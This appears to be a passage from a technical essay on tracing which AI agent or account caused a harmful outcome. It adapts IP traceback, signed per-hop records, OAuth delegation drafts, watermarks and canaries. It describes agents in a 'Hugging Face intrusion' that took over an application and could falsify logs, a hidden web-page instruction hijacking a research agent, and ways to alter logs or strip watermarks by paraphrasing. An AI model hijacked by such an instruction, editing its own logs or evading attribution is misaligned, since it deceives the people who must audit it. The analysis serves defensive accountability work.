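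A valid code shows that someone with the router's key made the mark during that interval, but not that the router was honest. A captured router still has its own key, and it can erase other routers' marks. It may also be able to copy a genuine mark from one packet to another. A code that covers the whole packet prevents this, but Song and Perrig suggest that, to save time, covering only the source and destination addresses may be enough. The router can then reuse the mark on other packets with the same addresses until the key changes, although the victim can respond by blocking that source address. Even a code over the whole packet doesn't stop the router from sending the same packet repeatedly, which could make an innocent sender look like the source of a flood.

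The scheme also has to fit into 16 bits. Five hold the distance, and the 11 left for the code are too few to identify a router on their own, so the victim needs a map of the routers that lead to it. The victim starts with the nearest routers and checks which of their neighbours on the map could have produced the codes it received. Song and Perrig say that existing tools could map the routes to more than 100,000 destinations a day, and that the map need not be recent if it contains the attack path. Waldvogel considers this infeasible on a large scale, because maps need continual updates and the probing would burden the network if many sites did it.

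An 11-bit code is also easy to guess. A random mark has a 1 in 2,048 chance of matching a given router, so if about 6,000 random marks get through in one interval, there is a 95% chance that at least one implicates that router. The victim would again have to count matches to find the real path. Agents have room for codes long enough to rule out guessing, but longer codes don't prevent marks from being deleted or replayed.

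### The nearest dishonest hop

Savage and colleagues assume that attackers have captured few routers. They call a captured router "effectively indistinguishable from an attacker", because it can remove everything the routers behind it recorded, so investigators have to deal with that router before tracing any further.

In *AK-PPM*, Xu, Hsu and colleagues consider mobile networks in which devices forward one another's packets and an attacker may control several of them. A packet can carry several marks, each with an authentication code that covers the previous mark. If a device changes, reorders or removes a mark in the middle, the codes no longer match. Further checks detect marks missing from either end. *Catching Moles in Sensor Networks* proves that nested marking, in which each device's code covers the earlier marks as well as the message, is both necessary and sufficient to resist forwarders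 that work together. Investigators can then find those forwarders one by one.

Xu and colleagues prove that, if enough packets arrive, their method always leads to a device the attacker controls or to one of that device's immediate neighbours. If no device tampers with the marks, the trace leads back to the source. If any do, the devices between the victim and the nearest tampering device still leave the marks intact, so the victim can verify that part of the path and trace it to the tampering device or the one next to it. The proof relies on each device being able to identify which neighbour sent it a packet.

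In general, an investigator can trust a trace only as far back as the nearest dishonest hop. In the payment example, suppose that R1 and R2 reported the supplier's correct bank details, but somebody at the accounting firm had set up A to replace them with a fraudster's. A then attaches a record that names R1 and R2 as the source of the false details. P correctly records that the order came from A, so A can't remove itself from the path. But the only evidence of what happened before A is A's own record. The trace is identical to the one in the original example, where R1 and R2 did pass on false details, so the buyer could get the blame for a fraud committed at the accounting firm.

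If agents use node append, they avoid the problem that Park and Lee analyse, because every honest agent marks every message it passes on. But agent A can still invent any number of earlier agents. A doesn't have to be malicious, since a language model that names the wrong sources by mistake, or because of an instruction hidden in a web page, breaks the trace in the same way.

Signatures from R1 and R2 would help, because A couldn't produce a signed summary with the false account number. A could still leave out a summary that contradicts its order, or attach a real one from an earlier purchase if the signature doesn't cover the date and the transaction. If R1 and R2 leave no evidence of their own, an investigator who suspects A can't rely on A's record of them. The buyer should therefore keep its own copies of what R1 and R2 sent. Those copies are suspect too, because the buyer would rather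 blame the accounting firm. Matching records from the two companies are fairly strong evidence, since each would like to blame the other. If the records disagree, the investigator needs one that neither company could have altered afterwards.

The Hugging Face intrusion had a similar weak point. Even a perfect network trace from Hugging Face's servers would have stopped at the Modal customer's application that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The logs that Hugging Face recovered from the agents' base went further, but the agents could have falsified them. Hugging Face could check only the entries about its own systems.

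## Keeping records at every hop

Packet marking records a path in the packets themselves, but each packet has little room, so a victim needs many of them to reconstruct the path. Routers can instead keep their own records of the packets they forward, which lets an investigator with a single packet check which routers handled it.

The volume of traffic makes it hard to keep full records at every hop. In the 2001 conference paper *Hash-Based IP Traceback*, Snoeren, Partridge and colleagues calculated that a router with 16 fast links would need 1.2 terabytes to store one minute of traffic. Anyone who broke into the router could also read the stored packets. The paper's system, the Source Path Isolation Engine (SPIE), stores a few bits per packet instead.

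### Tracing a single packet

A SPIE router first reduces each packet to the parts that normally stay the same along its path. It blanks out the header fields that routers often change, such as the time-to-live counter, and keeps the rest of the header and the first 8 bytes of the contents. These 28 bytes are nearly always enough to tell two packets apart. In a sample of 985,150 packets from a gateway at the University of Florida, about 0.00092% had the same 28 bytes as a different packet. On a local network at MIT the figure was 0.139%, because the traffic there ran between fewer addresses. Collisions on local networks do little harm, since they can only cause confusion at the two ends of a path.

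The router records the 28 bytes in a Bloom filter, a table of m bits that all start at 0. It computes k different hashes of the bytes. Each hash gives a position in the table, and the router sets the bit there to 1. To test whether the router forwarded a certain packet, an investigator computes the same k hashes for that packet and looks up those positions. If any of the bits is 0, the router did not forward the packet. If all are 1, it probably did, but other packets may together have set the same bits.

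After n packets, a given bit is still 0 with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn). The chance that all k bits are 1 by accident is therefore

P = (1 − (1 − 1/m)^(kn))^k ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

Snoeren and colleagues suggest three hashes and five bits of table per packet, which gives a false-positive rate of (1 − e^(−0.6))^3, or about 9.2%, when the table is full. Eight hashes and twelve bits per packet reduce it to 0.3%.

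An average packet is about 1,000 bits long, so storing five bits per packet takes space equal to 0.5% of the traffic. Snoeren and colleagues assume that the victim's security software has about one minute to recognise an attack packet and ask for a trace. A large router that handles 640 million packets a second needs 23.4 gigabytes to store a minute of records. The fastest memory of the time could hold a table for only about 5 milliseconds of this traffic, so the router would fill some 12,000 tables a minute and soon have to overwrite the old ones.

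The request contains the packet, the last router before the victim and the time of arrival. The computer that collects records for that part of the network copies the tables from the routers there, after which the search is no longer urgent. It starts at the last router and tests the packet against the tables of that router's neighbours. Wherever it finds a match, it goes on to test the matching router's neighbours, and it abandons the branches without a match. At the edge of its region, it passes the search to the next collector.

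If the routers work correctly, the result always contains the true path, because a Bloom filter never misses a packet that the router recorded. It may also contain some false routers. Suppose each router has at most d neighbours, and each table has a false-positive rate of p/d. Every router on the true path then adds at most p false ones on average, each of those adds another p, and so on. For a path of n routers the total is at most

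n(p + p² + p³ + …) = np/(1 − p).

With p = 1/8, a ten-router path gains fewer than 1.5 false routers on average. This calculation relies on each router choosing its own hash functions, so that an accidental match at one router doesn't make a match at the next more likely. Snoeren and colleagues simulated traces across a large Internet provider's backbone of about 70 routers, and the number of false routers stayed well below the bound.

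### Packets that change on the way

The test fails if a router changes any of the 28 bytes. Some routers split packets, replace their addresses or wrap them inside other packets. SPIE handles this with a second table, the transform lookup table. For each changed packet, the router stores 29 bits of the new packet's hash, 3 bits that describe the kind of change, and 32 bits of the data needed to undo it. If the data doesn't fit in 32 bits, those bits point to where the router keeps the rest.

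When a router splits a packet, for example, it records the packet's original length and the old values of its fragmentation fields. The collector finds the fragment in the table, rebuilds the start of the original packet from it, and uses the rebuilt part to continue the search.

This works because the changes follow a few fixed rules. They are also fairly rare. Snoeren and colleagues cite a study that found them in less than 3% of Internet traffic, although the study excluded address translation, which some gateways apply to nearly everything they forward. For those gateways, SPIE works backwards using their own translation rules.

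Agents, by contrast, rewrite at nearly every hop. In the payment example, the accounts agent A wrote its order from two summaries, and no rule can recover them from the order. Hashes can't match a paraphrase to its original either, since changing one letter of a text produces an unrelated hash. An investigator who had the payment order and could search every agent's hashes would find only A, which wrote it, and the payment agent P, which received it.

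The text that one agent sends is normally the text that the next receives, so the hash of the first agent's output matches the hash of the second's input. This links the two agents, as long as no software in between reformats the message. The matching hashes don't show which of an agent's inputs led to which output. The agent's control loop has this information, because it assembles the context for every model call. Each agent therefore has to record it for almost all its messages, whereas SPIE's routers kept such records for only a few packets.

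### A signed record for each hop

For the payment example, such a record could work as follows.

1. **Start the trace.** The buyer's software picks a random 128-bit trace identifier. Every agent copies it into its record, so an investigator can later find all the records of this purchase.
2. **Record the research.** The control loop of research agent R1 hashes everything in the model's context, including the web page, and then hashes the summary that R1 writes. It also notes the page's address. R2's control loop does the same.
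3. **Record the merge.** A's control loop hashes the two summaries, the buyer's request, A's own instructions and the finished order. It lists the records of R1 and R2 as parents, giving the hash of each. A record can have any number of parents, so both branches appear.
4. **Add the authority.** The control loop adds the time and the hash of a delegation token, which shows that somebody authorised A to do this work.
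5. **Sign.** The accounting firm signs the record with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce it without the private key. A sends P the order together with all three records.
6. **Check and continue.** P's control loop checks the signatures and confirms that the output hash in A's record matches the order. It then writes a record of its own, with A's as the parent.

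The hashes need to be cryptographic ones such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to construct two texts with the same hash. A's record might then take up this much space:

| Field | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | Random number shared by the whole purchase | 16 |
| Agent identifier | A's name within the accounting firm's domain | about 50 |
| Inputs | Four hashes | 128 |
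| Output | One hash | 32 |
| Parents | Two hashes | 64 |
| Time | Time of the order | 8 |
| Delegation token | One hash | 32 |
| Signature | Accounting firm's signature | 64 |
| **Total** | | **about 394** |

The other three records need about 300 bytes each, so the whole trace fits in 1.3 kilobytes, or roughly twice that if the agents write it as readable text with field names.

A 100-word order is only about 600 bytes long, so the trace would be longer than the message. That is proportionally more overhead than was rejected for routers. Snoeren and colleagues estimate that each added byte reduces a network's capacity by about 1%, because the average packet is only 128 bytes long, and 15 router addresses would lengthen such a packet by nearly half. But agents have enough bandwidth to send a couple of kilobytes in almost no time. Their records also need little storage. The 23.4 gigabytes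 that a large SPIE router fills in a minute would hold nearly 30 million agent records of 800 bytes.

Keeping these records also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and writes a signed record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call in tests, and less than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

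The control loop should keep the records out of the model's context, because providers charge by the token, long strings of random characters use many tokens, and the model might copy one wrongly. Size also becomes a problem when an agent merges very many inputs. An agent that combines 1,000 summaries would have to attach 1,000 records, or nearly a megabyte. It could attach only the records' hashes and leave the records with the operators whose agents made them, but an investigator would then depend on those operators still having them.

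To trace the payment, an investigator starts with P's record, follows the parent hash to A's, and then goes to R1's and R2's, which both contain the hash of the same web page. The hash can confirm what the page contained but can't reproduce it. If the fraudster has since changed the page, only a copy kept by the buyer will show the false bank details. Operators therefore have to store the texts too, for much longer than SPIE's one minute, since a supplier may not complain about a missing payment for weeks.

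A complete list of inputs also helps show that A skipped the check. If A had asked the supplier to confirm the details, any reply would have been in A's context. When the accounting firm signs a list without such a reply, it is asserting that A never received one.

The list has to include the agent's memory, because many agents keep notes from one task to the next. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, they found an add-on that instructed the agent to edit a file that influences its later behaviour. They also cite work on agents that serve several users from one shared memory, in which material from one user's task affected another's without any attack. If A had picked up a note from an earlier job that this buyer's details need no checking, a trace limited to the current purchase would miss it. A's record should list the memory file as an input and the earlier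 job's record as a parent.

### What the standards of 2026 record

No published standard covers this whole record, but several cover parts of it. The most familiar to programmers is distributed tracing, which companies use to find faults in systems made of many programs. Each program reports a "span", a timed entry for one piece of work, with a trace identifier and the identifier of the span that started it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for spans and is extending them to agents in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

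These conventions have grown quickly but are still unfinished. Successive versions added tool definitions, document retrieval, workflows and calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools (Greptime, 2026). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by August 21.

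A trace of this kind records identifiers, times and parents, and can include the text of the messages. Each span has only one parent, but it can also link to other spans, so a trace could represent the merge at A. The format doesn't require hashes or signatures, so whoever runs the database can change the entries. Nian and colleagues argue that monitoring tools in general address neither the integrity of the evidence nor the attribution of responsibility.

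Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets one company's agent send tasks to another's, gives each message and task an identifier. The two companies can use these identifiers to match their logs of a single hop. But the protocol doesn't require the sender to list the sources of what it sends.

Delegation tokens come from OAuth 2.0, the usual method for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server issues an access token that names the user, the software acting for the user, and what that software may do. Under a 2020 standard called Token Exchange, a service can swap a token it has received for a new one to use with the next service. The new token can contain an "act" claim, which names the current actor and can list earlier ones.

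That list is weaker evidence than it looks because the authorization server writes it alone, without any proof from the agents it names. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness and proposes a signed record for every delegation, with the two agents' identifiers, the time and, if needed, the limits on what the second agent may do. The server must sign each record, and the delegating agent should sign it too, so that neither can invent a delegation alone and the agent can't later deny it. The paper's sample record would be a little over a kilobyte with full-length signatures.

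*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate design. In its stronger versions, each agent signs a proof that contains a hash of the chain so far, and the server signs a new hash that combines the old one with the proof, so changing an earlier step would change every later hash. An agent joins the chain only when it acts towards somebody else, not when it merely receives a token, but a recipient can sign a separate acknowledgement that it accepted the task. The server can also hide some or all of the earlier agents from the next recipient.

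Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets most Internet standards. The June versions expire in December 2026. Two other proposals address the same gap. IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026) proposes a standard way to state that an agent is using someone else's authorization, and IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) would add signed evidence of the earlier hops.

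These records track who authorised whom, but the false bank details were passed along as information. If the buyer authorised A to arrange the payment, and A authorised P to make it, the delegation chain runs from the buyer to A to P. R1 and R2 only supplied facts, so even a perfect chain may not include them. If each did delegate a task to A, their two chains would have to merge there. Liu, Zhu and colleagues cover only linear chains and leave converging paths to future extensions. Prasad and colleagues allow branches but define no rules for joining them, and they leave reconstructing a branched history to a later audit.

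*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose authors include employees of Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, requires every agent to have exactly one identifier. Credentials that expire, preferably soon, tie that identifier to a cryptographic key. Many agents today identify themselves with a static API key, a long password that the operator's software sends with each request. Kasselman and colleagues call this an antipattern, because anyone with a copy can use the key and it doesn't identify who is using it. They also forbid giving the language model access to any credentials, because a prompt injection could trick it into revealing them, so the control loop has to do the signing.

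The draft by Kasselman and colleagues says an audit log must record the agent, the user it acts for, the tool or resource, the requested action, the decision to allow or refuse it, the time, and an identifier that connects related events. The log must also reveal tampering. The list doesn't include hashes of inputs or outputs, so the log would show that A had permission to send P an order, but not that the account number in the order came from R1 and R2. One of the signature methods the draft recommends covers a hash of the message, so P could at least prove what A sent.

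This draft has made the most progress towards a standard. An IETF working group has adopted it, and replaced the Kasselman and colleagues version with its own in September 2026. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, applies the same framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Each agent gets an identifier that the platform never assigns to another agent, and a separate issuer for each customer signs the agent's requests for access. This could help with account tracing, since a victim who had the identifier could ask the platform which customer it belonged to.

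### Measuring how much a log recovers

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log identifies the parties behind an action. Both measures use a responsibility chain, which runs from whoever carried out the action back to the person or organisation that first requested it. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log recovers the entire chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the log recovers, counting back from the action.

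In the payment example, R1 and R2 each read the page and A wrote the order, all on the buyer's behalf, so each of these three actions has a chain of two links. P made the payment on behalf of A, which was acting for the buyer, so that action's chain has three links.

| Logs available | Attribution completeness | Attribution chain depth |
|---|---|---|
| P only | 0% | 0.75 |
| P and A | 50% | 1.25 |
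| All operators | 100% | 2.25 |

P's log alone is enough to identify P and A in the payment chain and A in the order chain, a total of three links across four actions. A's log completes both chains by adding the buyer, but it doesn't record the research agents reading the page.

A depth of 1.25 means little without the true average, which is 2.25. Both measures compare the log with the correct answer, so they are useful for testing a system before an incident but not for judging a trace after a real one. They also share the weakness of delegation tokens, since the logs of P and A recover the full responsibility chain for the payment, but that chain doesn't include R1 or R2. Nian and colleagues say that when several agents jointly produce an outcome, the measure should cover the network of agents whose outputs influenced one another, but they don't give a formula.

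Nian and colleagues also don't report either measure for a deployed system. Their evidence is less direct and comes from a program they developed, which scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and produced 617 security findings. It rated 44% of them critical, and nearly two thirds of the 617 concerned tools that accept a model's output without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a system without basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. But there is some reason to doubt the count, because a later version of the program produced 680 findings when it scanned OpenClaw and then automatically dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms.

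The tests of Aegis are more informative. For every tool call, Aegis records the arguments, the result, the time and whether it allowed the call, and it signs the entry. But it identifies only the session and the agent that made the call, and it only partly captures earlier delegations. Nian and colleagues also built Aegis, and they acknowledge that they haven't yet fully audited any one system. Their results suggest that a single company can keep good records of its own agents with little overhead, but that following a chain across companies remains an unsolved problem.

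### When records are missing or misleading

Edge sampling still works when some routers don't take part, because the links skip over them, but a chain of agent records breaks wherever an agent keeps no record. Without A's record, P's record has no parent, and nothing connects the summaries to the order. In the payment example, an investigator could still bridge the gap because the account number appears on both sides. Without a matching string like that, the investigator might have only the timing, or the trace identifier if A had passed it along.

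Such gaps may be hard to notice. Kasselman and colleagues observe that a tool may be another AI agent, and their draft leaves communication between tools and services out of scope. A log that shows one call to a "supplier lookup" tool could omit several more agents, run by companies that neither the buyer nor the accounting firm has heard of.

An operator may also delete or edit its records. Nian and colleagues grade logs on a scale from 0 to 3. Anyone with access can change a level 0 log without leaving a trace. At level 1, the system allows only additions. At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry breaks every later link. At level 3, the operator also signs the entries, and outsiders can check them without relying on the operator's system.

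Even level 3 doesn't protect against the operator, which has the signing key and can rewrite the log from any point, recompute the hashes and sign everything again. It can also cut off the last entries, since no later hash depends on them. Outsiders can detect this only if they already hold something from the original log. Sending the records along with the messages automatically gives recipients part of that log. If the accounting firm altered A's record after the fraud, P would still have the first version, and the two signatures would prove that the firm had signed conflicting accounts. An operator can also regularly deposit its latest hash with an outside party. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log later isn't enough, because the signature can't show that nobody changed the log beforehand.

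The agent may edit the log, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the software that writes the log has to run where the agent can't reach it.

Anyone who steals the accounting firm's key can sign records in A's name, and those records will pass every check. Credentials that last an hour limit the damage to that hour, provided the thief can't backdate a record. To counter backdating, Prasad and colleagues have the authorization server reject any proof whose time differs from its own clock by more than about a minute. But short-lived keys make later checks harder. An investigator who examines the payment six months afterwards needs the public key that was valid when it was made, so somebody has to archive old keys. Prasad and colleagues warn that their scheme provides much weaker evidence after the event if proofs and keys aren't stored.

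An attacker can also direct the agent without invalidating the signature, stealing the key or altering the log. Suppose R1 follows a hidden instruction on the fraudster's page to report the new bank details as already confirmed. R1's control loop hashes the summary and the buyer's key signs the record as usual, because the control loop cannot detect that the model has followed the wrong instructions. The delegation token is also genuine, because the buyer authorised R1 to summarise web pages. Prasad and colleagues state that a valid chain does not imply that a request's content is safe or correct.

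The record still proves that R1 passed on the false confirmation and that the text came from the buyer's agent, and its list of inputs leads to the page where the instruction was hidden. Somebody has to read a stored copy of that page to find the instruction, because the hashes and signatures look the same whether or not R1 was hijacked.

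## Watermarks that identify the agent that wrote a passage

Signed records help only if somebody kept them. If the logs are gone, or someone has copied an agent's words into an email, the investigator may have only the text. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model puts into text as it writes, by slightly preferring some words over others. The preference is too slight for readers to notice, but someone with the right key can detect it later.

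### How a key changes the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. These tokens are words or parts of words and are unrelated to delegation tokens. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine how likely it is to write each one.

Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, describe the widely used green-list method. A secret key and the previous token together select part of the vocabulary, often a quarter, as "green". The model adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens. A detector with the same key recreates the green lists and counts how many tokens in the text were green. If G of n tokens are green, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, the detector calculates

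z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)).

Text written without the key has a z near 0. Suppose γ is 1/4 and a text of 100 tokens contains 45 green ones instead of the expected 25. Then z = 20/4.33, or 4.6, which is above the usual threshold of 4. About one in 30,000 unmarked texts would exceed that threshold. A text half as long with the same share of green tokens has a z of only 3.3, so the detector would not report a watermark.

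The mark also depends on the model having a choice about what to write next. When A copies an account number into its payment order, only one next digit is correct. A small bonus won't change which digit the model picks, and a large one would corrupt the number. The account number therefore carries almost no mark, even though it caused the harm, and an auditor has to rely on the words around it.

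Google has deployed a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini models. A watermark made with a vendor's key can show that a text came from that vendor's model, but thousands of agents may use the same model.

### One key for each agent

Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), a method published in 2026, gives each agent its own key. An auditor keeps a registry of which key belongs to which agent, and then needs only the final text. IET uses a marking method that Lau, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Waterfall*, developed so that writers could recognise copies of their work. It replaces the green list with a graded bonus:

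1. **Shuffle the vocabulary.** The agent's key and the previous token determine an order for all the tokens.
2. **Change the scores.** The program lays a wave, φ, over this order, so that it raises about half of the tokens and lowers the rest. With κ as the strength of the mark, the new score is

   old score + κ × φ(position of the token in the shuffled order).

3. **Write a token and shuffle again.** The order changes at every step, so the mark doesn't favour the same words throughout the text.
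4. **Score a window.** The auditor takes 64 tokens, recreates the orders under one agent's key, and averages the wave's values at the positions of the tokens that the text contains:

   S(key) = [φ(position of token 1) + … + φ(position of token 64)] / 64.

5. **Slide the window.** The auditor does this for every key in the registry, then moves the window along by 16 tokens and starts again.

Suppose the model has only three possible next words, "confirmed", "verified" and "checked", with scores of 3, 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The key puts them in the order "verified", "checked", "confirmed", and the wave's values at those positions are +1, 0 and −1. With κ = 0.8, the value in IET's main experiments, the score of "verified" rises from 2 to 2.8 and the score of "confirmed" falls from 3 to 2.2. The probabilities are now 32% for "confirmed", 58% for "verified" and 10%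 for "checked".

If every choice in the text were like this one, the right key would score 0.38 on average over all possible orders. A wrong key would average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in a window of 64 tokens, so the right key would usually score much higher. In a window of 16 tokens, the standard deviation would be 0.20, and a wrong key could easily come close to the right key's score.

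The number of keys also matters. In tests of IET, adding up to eight keys of agents that had written nothing lowered accuracy by no more than 0.3 percentage points. A registry for a whole industry would hold many more keys. In the three-word example, with 10,000 keys in the registry, about one wrong key would reach 0.38 by chance in any given window. An auditor would need longer passages, or some other reason to suspect only a few agents.

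IET finds where one agent's text ends by comparing the scores under each agent's key along the text. If R1's summary comes before R2's, the score under R1's key starts high and then falls as the score under R2's key rises. IET smooths each score over five windows and looks for a lasting change in which key scores highest, ignoring brief dips. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) suggests future work on a harder version of this task, where the models use different watermarking schemes as well as different keys. IET avoids this difficulty because all its agents use the same scheme.

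These settings limit how short a traceable passage can be. A passage of fewer than 64 tokens, or roughly 40 words, never fills a window, so every score for it also includes neighbouring text. The program also appears to require ten scores, which cover 208 tokens or about 135 words, before it looks for a boundary between two agents. A 100-word payment order would give only six scores, which might be enough to recognise A as its sole author but not to separate a sentence by R1 from the rest.

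### How well IET divides up a transcript

IET's developers tested it on conversations among four, five or six agents, all using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model. They arranged the agents in a chain, in a star around a central agent, or in a tree, and ran 484 samples for each of the nine combinations of size and arrangement. They joined the agents' messages into one text and scored IET's attributions on three measures. Token accuracy is the share of tokens assigned to the right agent. Overlap is the number of tokens that both IET and the true record assign to an agent, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over the agents. Transition similarity compares which agent follows which in the recovered and true records, with 1 as a perfect match.

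The results for four agents in a chain were:

| Method | Token accuracy | Overlap | Transition similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini reads the text and guesses | 32% | 0.19 | not measured |
| Statistical model matches each agent's typical text | 75% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Green-list watermark, one key per agent | 82% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| IET | 86% | 0.83 | 0.95 |

IET's token accuracy was between 82% and 87% in all nine settings, so the arrangement made little difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving each agent a key, since an ordinary green-list watermark comes within a few points of IET's accuracy. IET has a larger advantage in finding the transitions.

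IET's overlap scores are harder to interpret. With six agents in a chain, it had a token accuracy of 83% and an overlap of 0.84, but the overlap would be about 0.71 if its errors were spread evenly over agents that wrote similar amounts. The green-list watermark fits this pattern, with an accuracy of 79% and an overlap of 0.66. IET's errors may be concentrated on a few agents, or it may leave some tokens unassigned, which would lower accuracy without attributing those tokens to the wrong agent.

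The transitions also show the order of the text, which may not match the flow of information between agents. If someone pastes R2's summary below R1's, IET detects a transition from R1 to R2, even though neither agent read the other's work.

A second experiment used Who&When, a collection of annotated failures by groups of agents. The developers removed the agents' names and asked a language model to identify the agent at fault. With the names in place and no watermark, the model was right 35% to 54% of the time, depending on the prompting method. Without names, when the transcripts called every agent "Agent" or "assistant", it was right 0% to 4% of the time. When IET restored the identities, it was right 22% to 24% of the time.

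The developers also joined all the messages and cut them again at random points. IET raised the judge's accuracy on these transcripts from 25–34% to 35–37%. One prompting method did better on the scrambled transcripts with IET (37%) than on the intact ones (33%), so differences of a few points probably mean little.

The developers tested whether the mark made the agents' work worse by giving them 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school mathematics problems, with and without IET. They found no statistically significant difference for single agents or for groups that voted or debated. But with 100 problems of each kind, they could have missed a drop of several percentage points, and correct answers to math problems are weak evidence of the quality of a long summary.

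### When another agent rewrites the text

In the main experiment, the text kept each agent's words unchanged. But A wrote the entire payment order after reading the two summaries. A's model chose the words under A's key, so most of the watermark pattern in the order is A's. A later router similarly overwrites an earlier router's mark, though part of a watermark can survive.

Lau and colleagues measured how well their mark survives using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Their detector's AUROC was 0.992 on unaltered articles, 0.881 after a paraphrase, and 0.815 after another model had added a second mark. It fell to 0.775 when a model only used the article to answer questions about it, which is the closest of these tests to what A did with R1's summary. Some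 trace of the first author remains in that case, but it is far too weak to justify accusing anyone. IET's mark may well survive less often, since its strength was 0.8 and Lau and colleagues used 6.

The second writer's mark doesn't always replace the first. In *Lost in Overlap*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) had one watermarked model paraphrase short texts by another, with detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. When both models used weak green-list marks, the detectors found the first mark in 53% of the texts and the second in only 20%. With a strong second mark, they found the first in 4% and the second in 97%. They found some other kinds of second mark more often than the first even when the second was weak. An auditor who finds only A's pattern therefore can't conclude that A worked alone, and finding R1's pattern doesn't show that R1 wrote the final version.

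IET's developers tested it only against mild changes to the text. Translation into French and back reduced token accuracy by 2.4% of its original value, translation into Chinese and back by 5.3%, and regenerating a tenth of the text by 5.6%. The developers acknowledge that heavier rewriting erodes the signal.

Recent tests of other watermarks found that paraphrasing can greatly reduce detection. Mansouri and colleagues used texts of 1,500 tokens, about ten times as long as A's order, and a false-positive rate of 1%. The standard green-list detector found the mark in 42% of texts after one paraphrase and 24% after eight. Their own detector, which looks for stretches where the mark has survived, found it in 84% and 64%. For diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right, *DMark* (2025) reports that the best mark tested was detectable in 51% of texts after a paraphrase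 by another model.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) examines whether watermarks are reliable enough for court. Its three detectors recognised only 17% to 30% of unaltered watermarked texts, and they missed 199 of 200 paraphrases of texts they had originally recognised. The test was small, with all 200 paraphrases coming from 20 texts, and the models were weaker than most commercial ones. Tamim and Khan also cite a larger study in which detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. In their own tests, one detector wrongly flagged 5.4% of paraphrased human texts. Even a 1% false-positive rate is high when an auditor tries many keys, because 20 independent tests would produce at least one false match 18% of the time.

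Newer designs do better. *SAMark* (2026) ties the mark to the meaning of sentences, and had the highest detection rates in most comparisons with ten other watermarks. *AutoMark* (2026) presents ConcordMark, whose stronger version had the best detection after paraphrasing. A mark tied to meaning could in principle survive if an agent reworded a summary faithfully. But A reduced two summaries to one order, and may have kept little besides the supplier's name, the amount and the account number.

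The payment itself is harder to trace with a watermark, because P's call to the bank has fixed fields instead of sentences. *TRACE* (2026) argues that watermarks in an agent's text mostly disappear when software converts the text into tool calls, and proposes marking the agent's behaviour instead. This requires the agent to have more than one acceptable action to choose from. Often only one tool is suitable, and changing the agent's decision to add a mark would then damage its work.

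### Who has to cooperate

IET works only if every agent applies its key. An operator that rents its model usually can't change the model's internal scores, so the vendor would have to apply a separate key for each agent. A fraudster can avoid IET by running an agent without a key. Canaries don't need the operator's cooperation because they are in the material the agent reads.

The registry also creates a risk of forgery, because the auditor, or anyone who stole the registry, could use the key that identifies A's text to produce text with A's pattern. A digital signature avoids this problem because checking it requires only the public key. The IET paper leaves deliberate forgery and removal out of scope. Its method is more useful for sorting out an honest company's incomplete transcripts than for resolving a dispute between the buyer and the accounting firm.

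### Writing the sentence and causing the harm

Even a perfect watermark would show only which agent chose the words. In the payment example, it would correctly identify A as the author of the order. But A affected the outcome by skipping a check, which a watermark could not show because the skipped check produced no text.

Suppose instead that A's only job was to put the summaries into the bank's format, and that R1 had invented the account number. The watermark in the order would still point to A. If A had copied R1's sentences word for word, R1's watermark would survive in them, even if A had been told to leave those sentences out. The fraudster's web page might carry no agent's watermark.

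The same problem would arise with the assignments that agents passed along during the Hugging Face intrusion. A watermark in the last message would most likely identify the agent that reworded an assignment, not the one that came up with it.

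## Finding the account behind an agent by planting canaries

A watermark can help to identify the agent that wrote a text, but it doesn't reveal the account behind the agent. The canaries that Chocron and colleagues propose are meant to find that account, by giving the vendor something to search for in its logs. The search picks out sessions, and the vendor knows which account each one belongs to. (A session is one continuous run of model calls, such as a single conversation.)

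### From a planted signal to an account

Suppose an agent messages a pensioner, pretending to work for her bank. She reports it, and an investigator with legal authority takes over her side of the conversation.

1. **Choose the signals.** The investigator lists n signals that would look natural in this conversation, picks k of them at random and keeps the choice secret.
2. **Plant them.** The investigator works the k signals into the pensioner's replies. The agent has to read the replies to answer them, so the signals normally reach the model.
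3. **Note the time.** The investigator records when the agent received each reply and adds a margin for delays and for clocks that disagree.
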